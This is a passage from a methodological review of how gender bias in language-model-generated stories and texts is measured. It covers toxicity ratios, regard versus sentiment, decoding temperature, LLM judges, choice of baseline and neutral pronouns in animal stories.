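Ratios become unstable when both averages are small. GPT-2's average toxicity for prompts about Sikhism was 18 times that for Hinduism at 10 tokens, but 3.8 times at 40. Averages of 0.036 and 0.002 would give a ratio of 18 even if almost none of the texts were offensive. This is likely to be a bigger problem with current models, since developers train them not to write offensive text. Reporting both averages alongside the ratio would let readers see when they are small.

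### Offensive text that does not insult the group

A toxicity score applies to a whole text and does not identify who is being insulted. In one GPT-2 completion, a bride is the victim of a rape. Detoxify scored this text 0.98 out of 1, which counted towards toxicity for women, although the text does not disparage her. In another, written from a prompt about ladies, somebody calls a man a fool. That text scored 0.88 and also counted towards toxicity for women.

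How often a model writes about violence against women may well be worth measuring, but it is a different problem from insulting women. Akyürek and colleagues suggest also using prompts that start with the undesirable situation, such as "Math is difficult for", and checking which gender the model supplies. They also recommend having people rate a sample of the texts and publishing a table of results for several tools, prompt sets and settings instead of a single score.

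### Sentiment and regard in a newer model

The choice between sentiment and regard still affects conclusions. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) collected 19,200 short narratives about workers in 15 occupations from OLMo 3 7B, an open model with released versions from each stage of training. For half of the narratives, the prompt stated the worker's gender. In the base model's narratives, regard was significantly higher for women than for men, by 0.20 standard deviations, but sentiment was only 0.04 higher, which was not significant.

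A study that used only sentiment would have reported no gender gap. The 95% interval was −0.12 to 0.20 for sentiment and 0.07 to 0.33 for regard. These intervals overlap, so the same modest gap could have produced both results, and they don't prove that the two measures differ.

Regard also depended much more on the job than on gender. Teachers scored 2.15 standard deviations higher than mechanics, about ten times the gender difference. If a model makes most of its teachers women and most of its mechanics men, women will have higher regard overall even if the model describes male and female teachers the same way. Comparisons of regard between men and women therefore need to hold occupation constant, as Gadhia and colleagues did.

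### Length in stories

Length is less of a problem when researchers count who appears in a story. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, a study of newer models by Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), the first gendered word in a story almost always determined the main character's gender, so a longer story would rarely change the count. Length matters more when researchers measure how a story portrays the character, because a longer story has room for more words of every kind.

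*Once Upon a Bias* (2026) adjusts for story length when comparing bedtime stories requested for a daughter with stories requested for a son. It uses log-rate ratios, which compare the rates at which a category of words appears in the texts. If the daughter's story has 8 words about caring in 400 and the son's has 6 in 300, both have a rate of 2%. The ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the two extra words in the daughter's story don't count as bias.

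### Temperature in newer models

In theory, a higher temperature should bring the shares of men and women closer together. Gadhia and colleagues tested this at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, using prompts that left the worker's gender open. The odds that OLMo 3 wrote about a woman fell by 29% for each standard deviation increase in temperature, or by about 60% between 0.2 and 1.0. If 80% of the workers it wrote about in some occupation were women at 0.2, about 61% would be women at 1.0.

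This is a large effect, and its direction probably depends on the model's starting point. OLMo 3 overrepresented women relative to their share of the US workforce in all but the most male-dominated jobs. Flatter probabilities mean fewer women in jobs where most of the model's characters are women, but they should mean more in carpentry, where nearly all its characters are men. Gadhia and colleagues estimated a single effect for all occupations, so their result can't confirm this.

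Other recent results don't point in one direction:

- In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026), raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's bias rate from about 0.51 to 0.43 but barely affected Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it answers.
- In *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of stereotypes in Nepal, the same change raised agreement with biased statements from 0.36 to 0.43. Bias in generated text rose and fell without a steady trend.
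- In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B's choice of pronouns shifted modestly between temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7.

The Nepali study describes the rise in agreement as amplified bias, but the answers may simply have become more random. More random answers to an agree-or-disagree question would also move a score of 0.36 towards 0.5.

Changing the decoding method can greatly change the results for individual prompts while barely changing the average. Che and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B for stories about 60 occupations, and the share with a female main character was 78.6% with ordinary sampling at temperature 1 and 81.7% with greedy decoding. But under greedy decoding, each prompt produces either only women or only men, so every prompt is as far from parity as possible.

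### Models that fill in words out of order

Settings other than temperature also affect word choice. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps. At each step it predicts a word for every blank, and a rule determines which predictions to keep. Che and colleagues studied two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and found that the rule could change who appears in a story.

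LLaDA's standard rule keeps the proposed words with the highest probability and leaves the other blanks for a later step. If the model gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40%, it proposes "she" 40% of the time, but the rule is more likely to reject "she" than "he". If this effect is as strong as the researchers measured in LLaDA, "she" would end up in the text only 22% of the time. Raising the temperature did little to correct this.

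The order in which LLaDA fills in words also matters. It starts with the words it is most confident about, and these tended to make a male character more likely. When the model had no strong preference between men and women, 55% of main characters were men if it filled in one token per step, and 80% if it filled in four, which is faster. Together, the two effects explain why only 21% of its stories about managers had a female manager, even though the model gave one a probability of 66%. Measuring bias from those stories would attribute to the model a preference that came largely from the software around it. Che and colleagues recommend that studies of such models report the rule that sets the order and the number of tokens per step.

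### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, from February 2026, tested whether this changes implicit bias. The researchers used Bai and colleagues' word lists for 15 stereotypes and ran each list 50 times per model, with and without reasoning. These are the average bias scores:

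| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.30 |

The average fell by almost 40%, but only the OpenAI and Anthropic models clearly improved. The changes for Gemini and Llama were not significant. The method of comparison also varied by developer. For Claude and Gemini, the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For OpenAI, they compared GPT-4.1 with o3, so other differences between the two models could have contributed. For Llama, they told the model to think step by step.

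Reasoning had the largest effect on links between race and guilt and between gender and careers. It had almost no effect on links involving skin tone or body weight, perhaps because words such as "dark" and "thin" have other meanings. This pattern fits the researchers' suggestion that reasoning helps some models apply the values they learned in training. The researchers also acknowledge that these models may instead have become better at this particular test while remaining biased in other ways.

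Reasoning can raise bias scores, as it did on Marcuzzi and colleagues' side-by-side questions. Studies should report whether reasoning was on and not assume that it will raise or lower the scores.

Neither experiment used stories, where reasoning could have a different effect. In a word list, the model can detect that it has given every science word to Ben and correct the imbalance. When it writes one story about a nurse, it has no access to the nurses in its other conversations. Its reasoning could lead it to make the nurse a man because that is less predictable, but doing so every time would create an imbalance in the other direction. The direct test would be to give one model the same story prompts with reasoning on and off.

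### Finding out who a story is about

After collecting the stories, the researcher has to determine each main character's gender. The simplest method is to count pronouns, which fails when other characters get more attention. For example, the passage "The nurse waved to his wife. She smiled, picked up her bag and said she would call." has three female pronouns and one male, so a majority rule would label the nurse a woman.

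Pronoun counts also fail when a character tells the story as "I". Among Gadhia and colleagues' narratives with a stated gender, 15.9% were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) avoided both problems by asking models for the main character's full name and inferring gender from that. The inferred gender was correct for 98.77% of 3,000 hand-labelled stories. This method works only if the prompt asks for a name or the model reliably supplies one.

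Another solution is coreference resolution, in which a program uses context to identify who or what each pronoun refers to. In the example, it would link "his" to the nurse and the other three pronouns to the wife. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of stories about animals, used the program FastCoref and compared its labels with hand labels for 200 stories. The researchers also read the stories it had labelled as having no gender, because mistakes were likely there.

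Many recent studies ask a second language model, often called a judge, to read the story and name the character's gender. Che and colleagues compared a judge with human readers and with rules that infer gender from pronouns. On stories where the judge and the rules disagreed, people found the judge correct 72% of the time and the rules 23%. The scoring method affected the main result, since LLaDA's standard generation rule appeared to amplify stereotypes less when gender was labeled by the pronoun rules than by the judge.

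The same judge was 98.5% accurate on a sample of 300 stories. The two figures are compatible because most stories are easy to judge. If 5% of stories are disputed, and the judge is right on 72% of those and 99% of the rest, its overall accuracy is still almost 98%.

The remaining errors matter most if they follow a pattern. *ProText* (2026), a dataset for studying how models refer to people's gender, reports that its judge did especially badly when the main character had no gendered references but a second character did. Suppose the main character is a nurse whose gender is never given. If the judge labels the nurse a woman, either because of the second character or because most nurses are women, it adds a stereotype that the story doesn't contain. Such errors would distort any comparison that depends on how often a model leaves gender out.

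Random scoring errors make a gap between groups look smaller. Gadhia and colleagues tested their judge on narratives generated from prompts that stated a gender. The judge matched the stated gender in 90.5% of them, found no gender in 4.0% and chose a different one in 5.5%. If errors were equally common for women and men, a true gap of 0.80 between their shares would appear as about 0.71. Some of these mismatches may not be the judge's errors, since the story may have contained no clue to gender or not followed the prompt.

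Counting gendered words doesn't show what the characters do, even if every label is correct. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* acknowledges that these counts don't show, for instance, which character is the aggressor.

### How well judges match people

Judging whether a text is biased or helpful is harder than identifying a character's gender, and published agreement figures vary widely. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) reports 98.8% agreement between a Claude Opus 4.8 judge and a human who each labeled 720 responses as "equal", "privileged" or "marginalized". The human was one author, who knew the study's hypotheses but not the judge's labels. The paper notes the risk of confirmation bias and recommends using several independent raters.

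*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) had people rate 198 chatbot answers from 1 to 5, with three ratings per answer. The judge's scores correlated with the average human rating at 0.56 for how technical an answer was and 0.42 for how helpful it was. Both correlations were higher than those between individual raters.

A judge that correlates more strongly with the average of three people's ratings than those people correlate with one another isn't necessarily better than a person. As the paper explains, averaging the three ratings removes some of their random variation. If individual raters correlate with one another at 0.30, a fourth rater of the same quality would correlate with the average of the other three at about 0.41. A fair comparison would test the judge and an additional person against the same average.

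Judges may also use the scale differently from people. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), people's bias ratings rose with the judge's but covered a narrower range. Their ratings were higher than the judge's for the answers it rated least biased and slightly lower for those it rated most biased. The judge could therefore rank two models correctly and still exaggerate the difference between them.

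The quality of the writing can affect a judge too. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation to texts and found that judges, especially the less robust ones, reported more bias. The paper acknowledges that the errors may have exposed bias the judges had previously missed. If they didn't, a high temperature could raise a bias score just by making the text messier.

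### Why agreement between judges does not prove accuracy

Researchers often check a judge by replacing it with another. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, did this in a study of 20 models that accept images. They attached a photo of a supposed user, asked for a story about an imaginary person and tested whether the character's job, education and other traits depended on the user's gender or race. Qwen3-32B extracted the traits from the stories. When two other language models did the extraction instead, the 20 models' bias scores correlated with the original ones at 0.99 for gender and at 0.96 and 0.97 for race.

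This is good evidence that the ranking of the 20 models doesn't depend on which of these extractors is used, but weaker evidence that the scores are right. If one extractor scored every model 10 points higher than another did, their scores would still correlate perfectly. The extractors may also make the same mistakes, because language models learn from similar text. And the prompt told the writer to state each trait explicitly, which makes extraction much easier than in an ordinary story.

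The scoring formula could also exaggerate bias when jobs are rare, and changing the extractor would not reveal this. As the paper describes it, the researchers calculate an imbalance for each job and then average over the jobs. A job that appears in only one story gets the maximum score of 100, because it can only be linked to a male user or a female user. A job that appears in four stories would average about 38 by chance even if the model ignored the user's gender. Unless the researchers excluded rare jobs, a model that gives its characters more varied jobs would look more biased. This could also partly explain why scores were much higher for stories than for the study's other two tasks.

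Hirota and colleagues compared their judge with people, who agreed with it in 97 of 100 cases. However, those cases came from another task, in which the judge decided which of two explanations was more technical. The agreement is therefore weak evidence of how accurately the judge extracted traits from stories.

A judge model may also score its own writing. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to classify free-text responses, and it was also one of the models they tested. Two of the researchers checked 150 responses and agreed with the judge about as closely as they agreed with each other. This supports the judge's classifications on average, but only a separate check of GPT-5.4-mini's responses could show that it didn't score its own texts more leniently.

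### What human readers add

People can notice problems that the scoring categories leave out. *Developing A Framework to Support Human Evaluation of Bias* (Healey, Byrum and colleagues, 2025) had models answer *BBQ* questions in their own words. In one, an elderly man talks to a much younger man, and the model has to say who has trouble remembering things. GPT-4o replied that it was probably the elderly man, then added that this was an assumption. That answer falls between "unknown" and choosing him, but a judge with only the original options would have to pick one.

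The researchers' first scoring scheme covered so many aspects of an answer that raters often disagreed. They replaced it with the single question of whether the model answers in an equivalent way when the two people swap places. In one pair, GPT-4o stated outright that a grandfather did not value equal rights, but wrote only that "it appears" a grandson did not. The researchers compared many pairs because one proves little. To save time, they used a program to remove the clearly equivalent pairs, and people read the rest.

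Human readers also found faults in the test itself. In one *BBQ* item, police arrest one of two men after a shooting, and the expected answer to "Who was responsible?" is the man they arrested. A model answered "unknown" because no trial had established his guilt, and more than one reader agreed with it. Automatic scoring would have marked this answer wrong, and so would a second judge with the same answer key.

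For stories, a small human check is more useful if it concentrates on difficult cases. Suppose a judge and a pronoun rule disagree on 5% of 10,000 stories. A random sample of 300 would include only about 15 disputed ones. The researcher could instead have people read 150 disputed stories and 150 on which the two methods agree, then weight the results by how common each kind is. The second group is still needed to find errors that both methods share. At least two people who don't know the hypotheses should label each story, and the study should report accuracy separately for women, men and characters without a gender.

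## What counts as an unbiased set of texts?

Counting the women and men in a set of stories doesn't show whether the set is biased. The researcher also needs a standard to compare the counts with. Studies of writing tasks use four:

- equal shares, where each group appears equally often
- real-world proportions, where each group appears as often as it does in a population such as a country's workforce
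- human writing, where each group appears as often as it does when people write on the same subject
- equal treatment, where the texts describe members of different groups in similar ways, however often each group appears

Suppose women hold 20% of the engineering jobs in a country, and people who write a story about an engineer there choose a woman 30% of the time. Three invented models each write a large number of such stories:

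| Model | Engineers who are women | Women described as caring | Men described as caring | Standards the stories meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 20% | Equal shares |
| B | 20% | 40% | 40% | Real-world proportions, equal treatment |
| C | 30% | 60% | 20% | Human writing |

A model can meet the equal treatment standard with any share of women in its texts. It can meet the other three standards together only if the workforce and human writers are both evenly split.

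Choosing a metric often means choosing a standard for what counts as unbiased. Model B matches the workforce exactly, but its distance from parity and its stereotype score are both 0.60 because both metrics use an even split as the standard.

### Shares of women and men

*Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) counts an occupation as equally represented only if exactly 12 of its 24 stories are about women. With the paper's method for reducing bias, Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved this in 21 of 25 occupations. A model that chose each character's gender by a fair coin toss would get exactly 12 only 16% of the time, or in about four of the 25. The characters' genders therefore can't have been independent fair choices, and a model with no preference would fail this test in most occupations. A better test is whether the difference from an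 even split is larger than chance would produce.

Equal shares also depend on which groups the researcher lists. With three genders, a third of all characters would have to be non-binary. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) instead used the share of the US population that identifies as non-binary, about 1.6%. GPT-4o-mini exceeded that share in 12 of 63 occupations and wrote no non-binary characters in 35. If the true rate were 1.6%, only two or three occupations would have none by chance, given 200 texts per occupation (100 from each of two prompts). But the researchers counted a character as non-binary only if the text used a term such as "non-binary", so characters referred to only as "they" did not count.

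Comparing texts with real-world proportions requires choosing a population. Shieh and colleagues used the US census and found that women appeared at a median of 1.07 times their share and non-binary people at 0.10 times theirs. Seth, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) found in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* that GPT-4 represented India's dominant castes and religions far beyond their population shares, even when the prompts encouraged diversity. Few people would defend that result by any standard, but gender at work is a harder case because matching the workforce means reproducing an imbalance that many people want to change.

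*More Women, Same Stereotypes* compares one set of stories with several standards. Ten models wrote 75 stories for each of 106 occupations, and women were typically 65% to more than 80% of the main characters, well above an even split. The share of men was 14 to 29 percentage points below US labour data, averaged over occupations, and 19 to 35 points below people's ratings of how male each job seemed in a 2003 study.

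The researchers also ranked the jobs by the share of men in each model's output and used Kendall's tau to compare this ranking with the labour data and people's ratings. The correlations were 0.34 to 0.66 with the labour data and 0.46 to 0.74 with the ratings, and all ten models were closer to the ratings. If a model makes 95% of secretaries and 60% of mechanics women, it has too many women in both jobs by an equal-shares standard, but it still ranks the two jobs in the stereotypical order.

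The comparison slightly favours the ratings because the labour data group some jobs together, such as writers and authors, while the ratings separate them. If a model distinguishes between two jobs in the same group, only the ratings can match that distinction. This could explain part of the difference between the correlations, which was as small as 0.03 for GPT-4o.

### Descriptions of women and men

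Mickel and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B for personas and biographies without mentioning gender. They also found more women than men in most occupations, and a higher share of women than in the US workforce. In an earlier version of the paper, they noted an exception for manual jobs such as plumber and carpenter, where the share of women had hardly changed.

They then tested whether the models described women and men alike. For each occupation and prompt, they collected at least 100 texts about each gender, which took about 1,000 texts on average because one gender was often rare. They identified the words that were significantly more common for women or for men. They did the same with texts from prompts that specified a woman or a man, and compared the two sets of words:

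score = average distance to the words for specified women − average distance to the words for specified men

The distance is small when two words have similar meanings, so a negative score means that a set of words is closer to those used when the prompt asked for a woman than to those used when it asked for a man. In every occupation and model that could be tested, the score was negative for women and positive for men. When a model wrote about a woman without being told to, it described her in much the same terms as when the prompt asked for one.

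Words about empathy and yoga were more common for women, and words about sports were more common for men. Words such as "inspire", "diversity" and "advocate" were associated with women. Mickel and colleagues argue that even such praise can do harm, for example by making women responsible for fixing inequality at work.

The score shows which way the descriptions differ but not how much. A word that appears in 30% of women's biographies and 15% of men's can count the same as one that appears in 90% and 5%. The researchers included only words that distinguished the genders, so their finding that about 90% of word groups contained words at least 50% more common for one gender is less striking than it sounds. The 30 groups that recurred in at least three occupations in every model are better evidence.

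From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini, the share of women rose, and the descriptions became more like those written when a gender is specified. These two changes can compound. If half of a model's biographies of women contain a stereotype, raising the share of women from 40% to 70% raises the share of all biographies that stereotype a woman from 20% to 35%.

A set of texts can avoid stereotypes and still treat groups unequally. In the earlier version, words about family were more common for men, which goes against the usual stereotype but is still unequal treatment.

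An older method compares whole texts. *Subtle Biases Need Subtler Measures* (Kumar, Yunusov and Emami, 2024) introduced the Creativity-Oriented Generation Suite, which combines 12 writing tasks, such as short stories and poems, with 30 themes to make 360 default prompts. GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Mixtral answered each prompt as written, then again with an added line telling the model that it understood what it was to be, for example, a woman or a Black person. A program converted each text to a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how far each new version was from the default.

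The bias score is the standard deviation of the average distances between the default texts and each identity's texts. If the default texts are on average 0.10 from the "man" texts, 0.20 from the "woman" texts and 0.15 from the "non-binary" texts, the score is about 0.04. The default texts were closest to those for white, straight and male identities, except on race for LLaMA-2, whose default texts were closest to the "Black" texts. The differences were statistically significant only for LLaMA-2.

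If the default texts are close to the "man" texts, the model might write as a man when no gender is given. Or it might write about womanhood when told to be a woman, but change little when told to be a man. The distances alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Mickel and colleagues' method is more informative because it compares texts about women and men from the same prompt and lists the words that differ.

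### Animal stories

Most studies of how language models write about people in jobs now find more women than men. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh studied stories about talking animals instead, partly because they thought developers were unlikely to have trained models specifically for such stories. They asked models to use up to three sentences to complete a line such as "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving".

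They varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit) and the place (farm, kitchen, river or store). They ran five of the six models at three temperatures and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at two, because its default temperature is also its maximum. They generated 50 stories for each combination of animal, place, model and temperature, for a total of 23,800.

Overall, 40.6% of the animals were masculine, 2.2% were feminine and 57.2% had no gender. Most of the neutral outputs called the animal "it", and the rest repeated a noun such as "the bear". Almost none used "they", although mentioning gender in a prompt made "they" more likely in Gao and Kreiss's experiment.

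The size of the imbalance depends on what the researcher does with the neutral outputs. If they stay in the total, the gap between masculine and feminine is 0.406 − 0.022, or 0.38. If the researcher drops them, it is 0.384 ÷ 0.428, or about 0.90. The same two calculations for each model give:

| Model | Neutral | Masculine | Feminine | Gap with neutral outputs counted | Gap with neutral outputs dropped |
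|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 0.63 | 0.95 |

Mistral has the second-smallest gap by one calculation and the largest by the other. The only feminine characters in its 4,200 stories were nine cats.

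The feminine share may be even lower than reported. The researchers checked 50 of the 513 stories that their program had labelled feminine and found that ten had no gender. If the same proportion of all 513 were mislabelled, the true share would be about 1.7%.

Temperature made little difference. The researchers tried a fairly narrow range, from 0.75 to 1.25 for most models, so this doesn't conflict with the large effect that Gadhia and colleagues found between 0.2 and 1.0. The researchers also say that where a story was set had only a minor effect. That is true for feminine characters, who made up 1.6% to 2.8% of the total, but the masculine share ranged from 31.6% at the river to 45.8% in the store. With almost 6,000 stories per setting, this difference is far too large to be chance.

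GPT-4o also wrote stories for *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, and most of the workers in them were women. A single figure for its gender bias in fiction would therefore mean very little. The prompts differed in more than the kind of character. The one about workers asked for a full name, which makes it hard to leave the character's gender open.

### The comparison with human writers

Finkley and colleagues took their human figures from *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), an article that Walsh wrote with journalists at The Pudding, a data-journalism outlet. In the article's survey, 1,327 people completed nearly the same line. They made 39.8% of the animals masculine and 13.4% feminine, and left 46.7% without a gender. From this, Finkley and colleagues conclude that the models were six times less likely than people to write a feminine character.

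But the survey used only the river, while the models' 2.2% covers all four settings. These are the results for the river alone:

| Writers | Neutral | Masculine | Feminine | Gap with neutral outputs counted | Gap with neutral outputs dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Models | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 0.29 | 0.84 |

The like-for-like ratio is 13.4 ÷ 2.8, or 4.8, closer to five than six. The models were also 1.4 times as likely as people to leave out gender, more than the 1.2 times reported in the paper. Compared with human writing, the models' writing looks almost the same if neutral outputs are counted and much more imbalanced if they aren't. The models wrote fewer masculine characters than people did, so their masculine bias is larger only relative to the number of feminine characters.

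The survey's respondents were readers of The Pudding who saw it on social media or by email and could win merchandise. More of them identified as female (578) than male (413), and 290 did not give their gender. They may not write like the general public, or like children's authors. Unlike the models' prompt, their instructions also mentioned a 1980s study with surprising results.

Published books give another human standard. Among animal characters in about 300 popular picture books, The Pudding counted 66.1% as "he", 31.3% as "she" and 2.6% as other, or about two "he" characters for each "she". The ratio was three to one in the survey and more than 11 to one in the models' river stories. Ratios are easier to compare than neutral shares here because The Pudding's percentages leave out animals with no pronoun, gendered title or gendered family role. Research on human-written books often excludes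 such characters too. *Sixty years of gender representation in children's books* excluded the 2.45% of books whose main character was non-binary or had no clear gender. An exclusion that small hardly changes a result, although excluding 57% can change it completely.

### The argument over neutral language

Finkley and colleagues argue that neutrality can erase female characters. A parent who asks for animal stories will get many animals called "it", a good number of males and almost no females. The researchers suspect that developers have encouraged neutrality to avoid bias. Walsh says in UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) that the companies have "basically erased female animal characters". The researchers support neutral language that recognises non-binary people, but they don't think calling a bear "it" does so.

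The data clearly show that female characters are missing, but only partly support the explanation that neutral wording replaced them. That could be true of many female cats, since people left 52.7% of cats without a gender and the models left 88.6%. The explanation doesn't fit the dogs, because in the river setting the models used neutral wording for them less often than people did (35.9% against 43.3%). Yet people made 12.7% of their dogs female, while the models did so in only 19 of 3,400 dog stories across all settings. OLMo 3 doesn't fit the explanation either, since it was the most neutral model but had the second-highest share of female characters.

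Simply discouraging neutral outputs could worsen the gender imbalance. If Claude gave its neutral animals genders in the same proportions as its gendered ones, 90% of its animals would be male. Finkley and colleagues instead recommend training models to distribute genders more equally, with neutral characters as one possibility.

The case for neutral language is that the prompt doesn't give the animal a gender, so the model doesn't need to invent one. On *BBQ*, leaving the question open is the correct answer. Neutral wording also leaves room for people who are neither women nor men, which an even split between "he" and "she" does not. For this reason, many institutions recommend "they" for a person of unknown gender. *What do they mean?* (Batista da Costa, Tenenbaum and Grandison, 2024), a review of research on the pronoun, describes two experiments in which people wrote stories from prompts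 with different pronouns. With "they", 18% and 31% of the characters were female, compared with 12% and 17% with "he".

Even with neutral wording, most of the characters in those figures were still male. In another experiment in the review, both "they" and "the applicant" led people to picture a man more often, while "he or she" did not. *Beyond She and He* (Jäggi, Gygax and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar result in Finnish and Turkish, which have no gendered pronouns. People who read about a person in those languages mostly chose a picture of a man. But the paper also cites an English experiment in which readers of "they" chose pictures of women, men and people with a less typical appearance about equally often.

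Everyday speech may lead children to picture a boy when a story mentions a kid. *Kids and Girls* (Leshin, Benitez and colleagues, 2025) studied 822 pairs of parents and children, mostly in the United States, and found that parents used neutral words such as "kid" more often for boys and gendered words such as "girl" more often for girls. None of this research tested how readers picture a talking bear called "it", which could differ from how they picture a person called "they".

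The two ways of calculating the gap amount to different assumptions about readers. Let *r* be the share of neutral characters that readers picture as male minus the share they picture as female. The gap in readers' minds is then

gap = 0.38 + 0.57 × *r*

If readers picture as many females as males, or no gender at all, *r* is zero and the gap stays at 0.38. Dropping the neutral outputs is correct only if readers picture neutral characters as male or female in the same proportions as the gendered characters, which makes *r* 0.90. If readers followed the proportions in the survey responses that gave a gender, *r* would be 0.50 and the gap about 0.67.

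### Disagreements about values and about facts

Researchers could measure *r* by giving people neutral stories and asking them to describe or draw the animal. With 400 readers, they could estimate *r* to within about 0.10. The readers should include children, because the concern is mainly about them.

Other factual questions remain open. Researchers could test whether post-training causes the neutral wording by giving the animal prompt to OLMo 3 at each released stage of its training, as Gadhia and colleagues did with stories about workers. A survey that gave a representative sample of people all four settings and the exact prompt the models received would provide a better human standard. An experiment with families could vary both the share of female characters and how those characters are described, to show which matters more to children.

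Data can't decide whether stories should reflect the world as it is. Someone who generates fictional patients to train nurses has good reason to want proportions that match real patients, while a publisher of picture books may prefer an even split. People who agree on how readers picture a bear whose gender isn't stated can still disagree about whether to leave its gender open or show children more female characters. Asking a panel which texts are harmful, as in *StereoTales*, records the panel's values but doesn't show that others should share them.

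Evidence can still narrow such disagreements. If most children pictured the neutral bear as male, calling it "it" would neither leave its gender open in practice nor give them a female character, so both sides would have a reason to want something else. If children pictured it in many different ways, the case for neutral wording would be much stronger. In the meantime, readers can calculate the gap either way if a study reports the masculine, feminine and neutral shares separately, but not if it reports only 0.38 or only 0.90.
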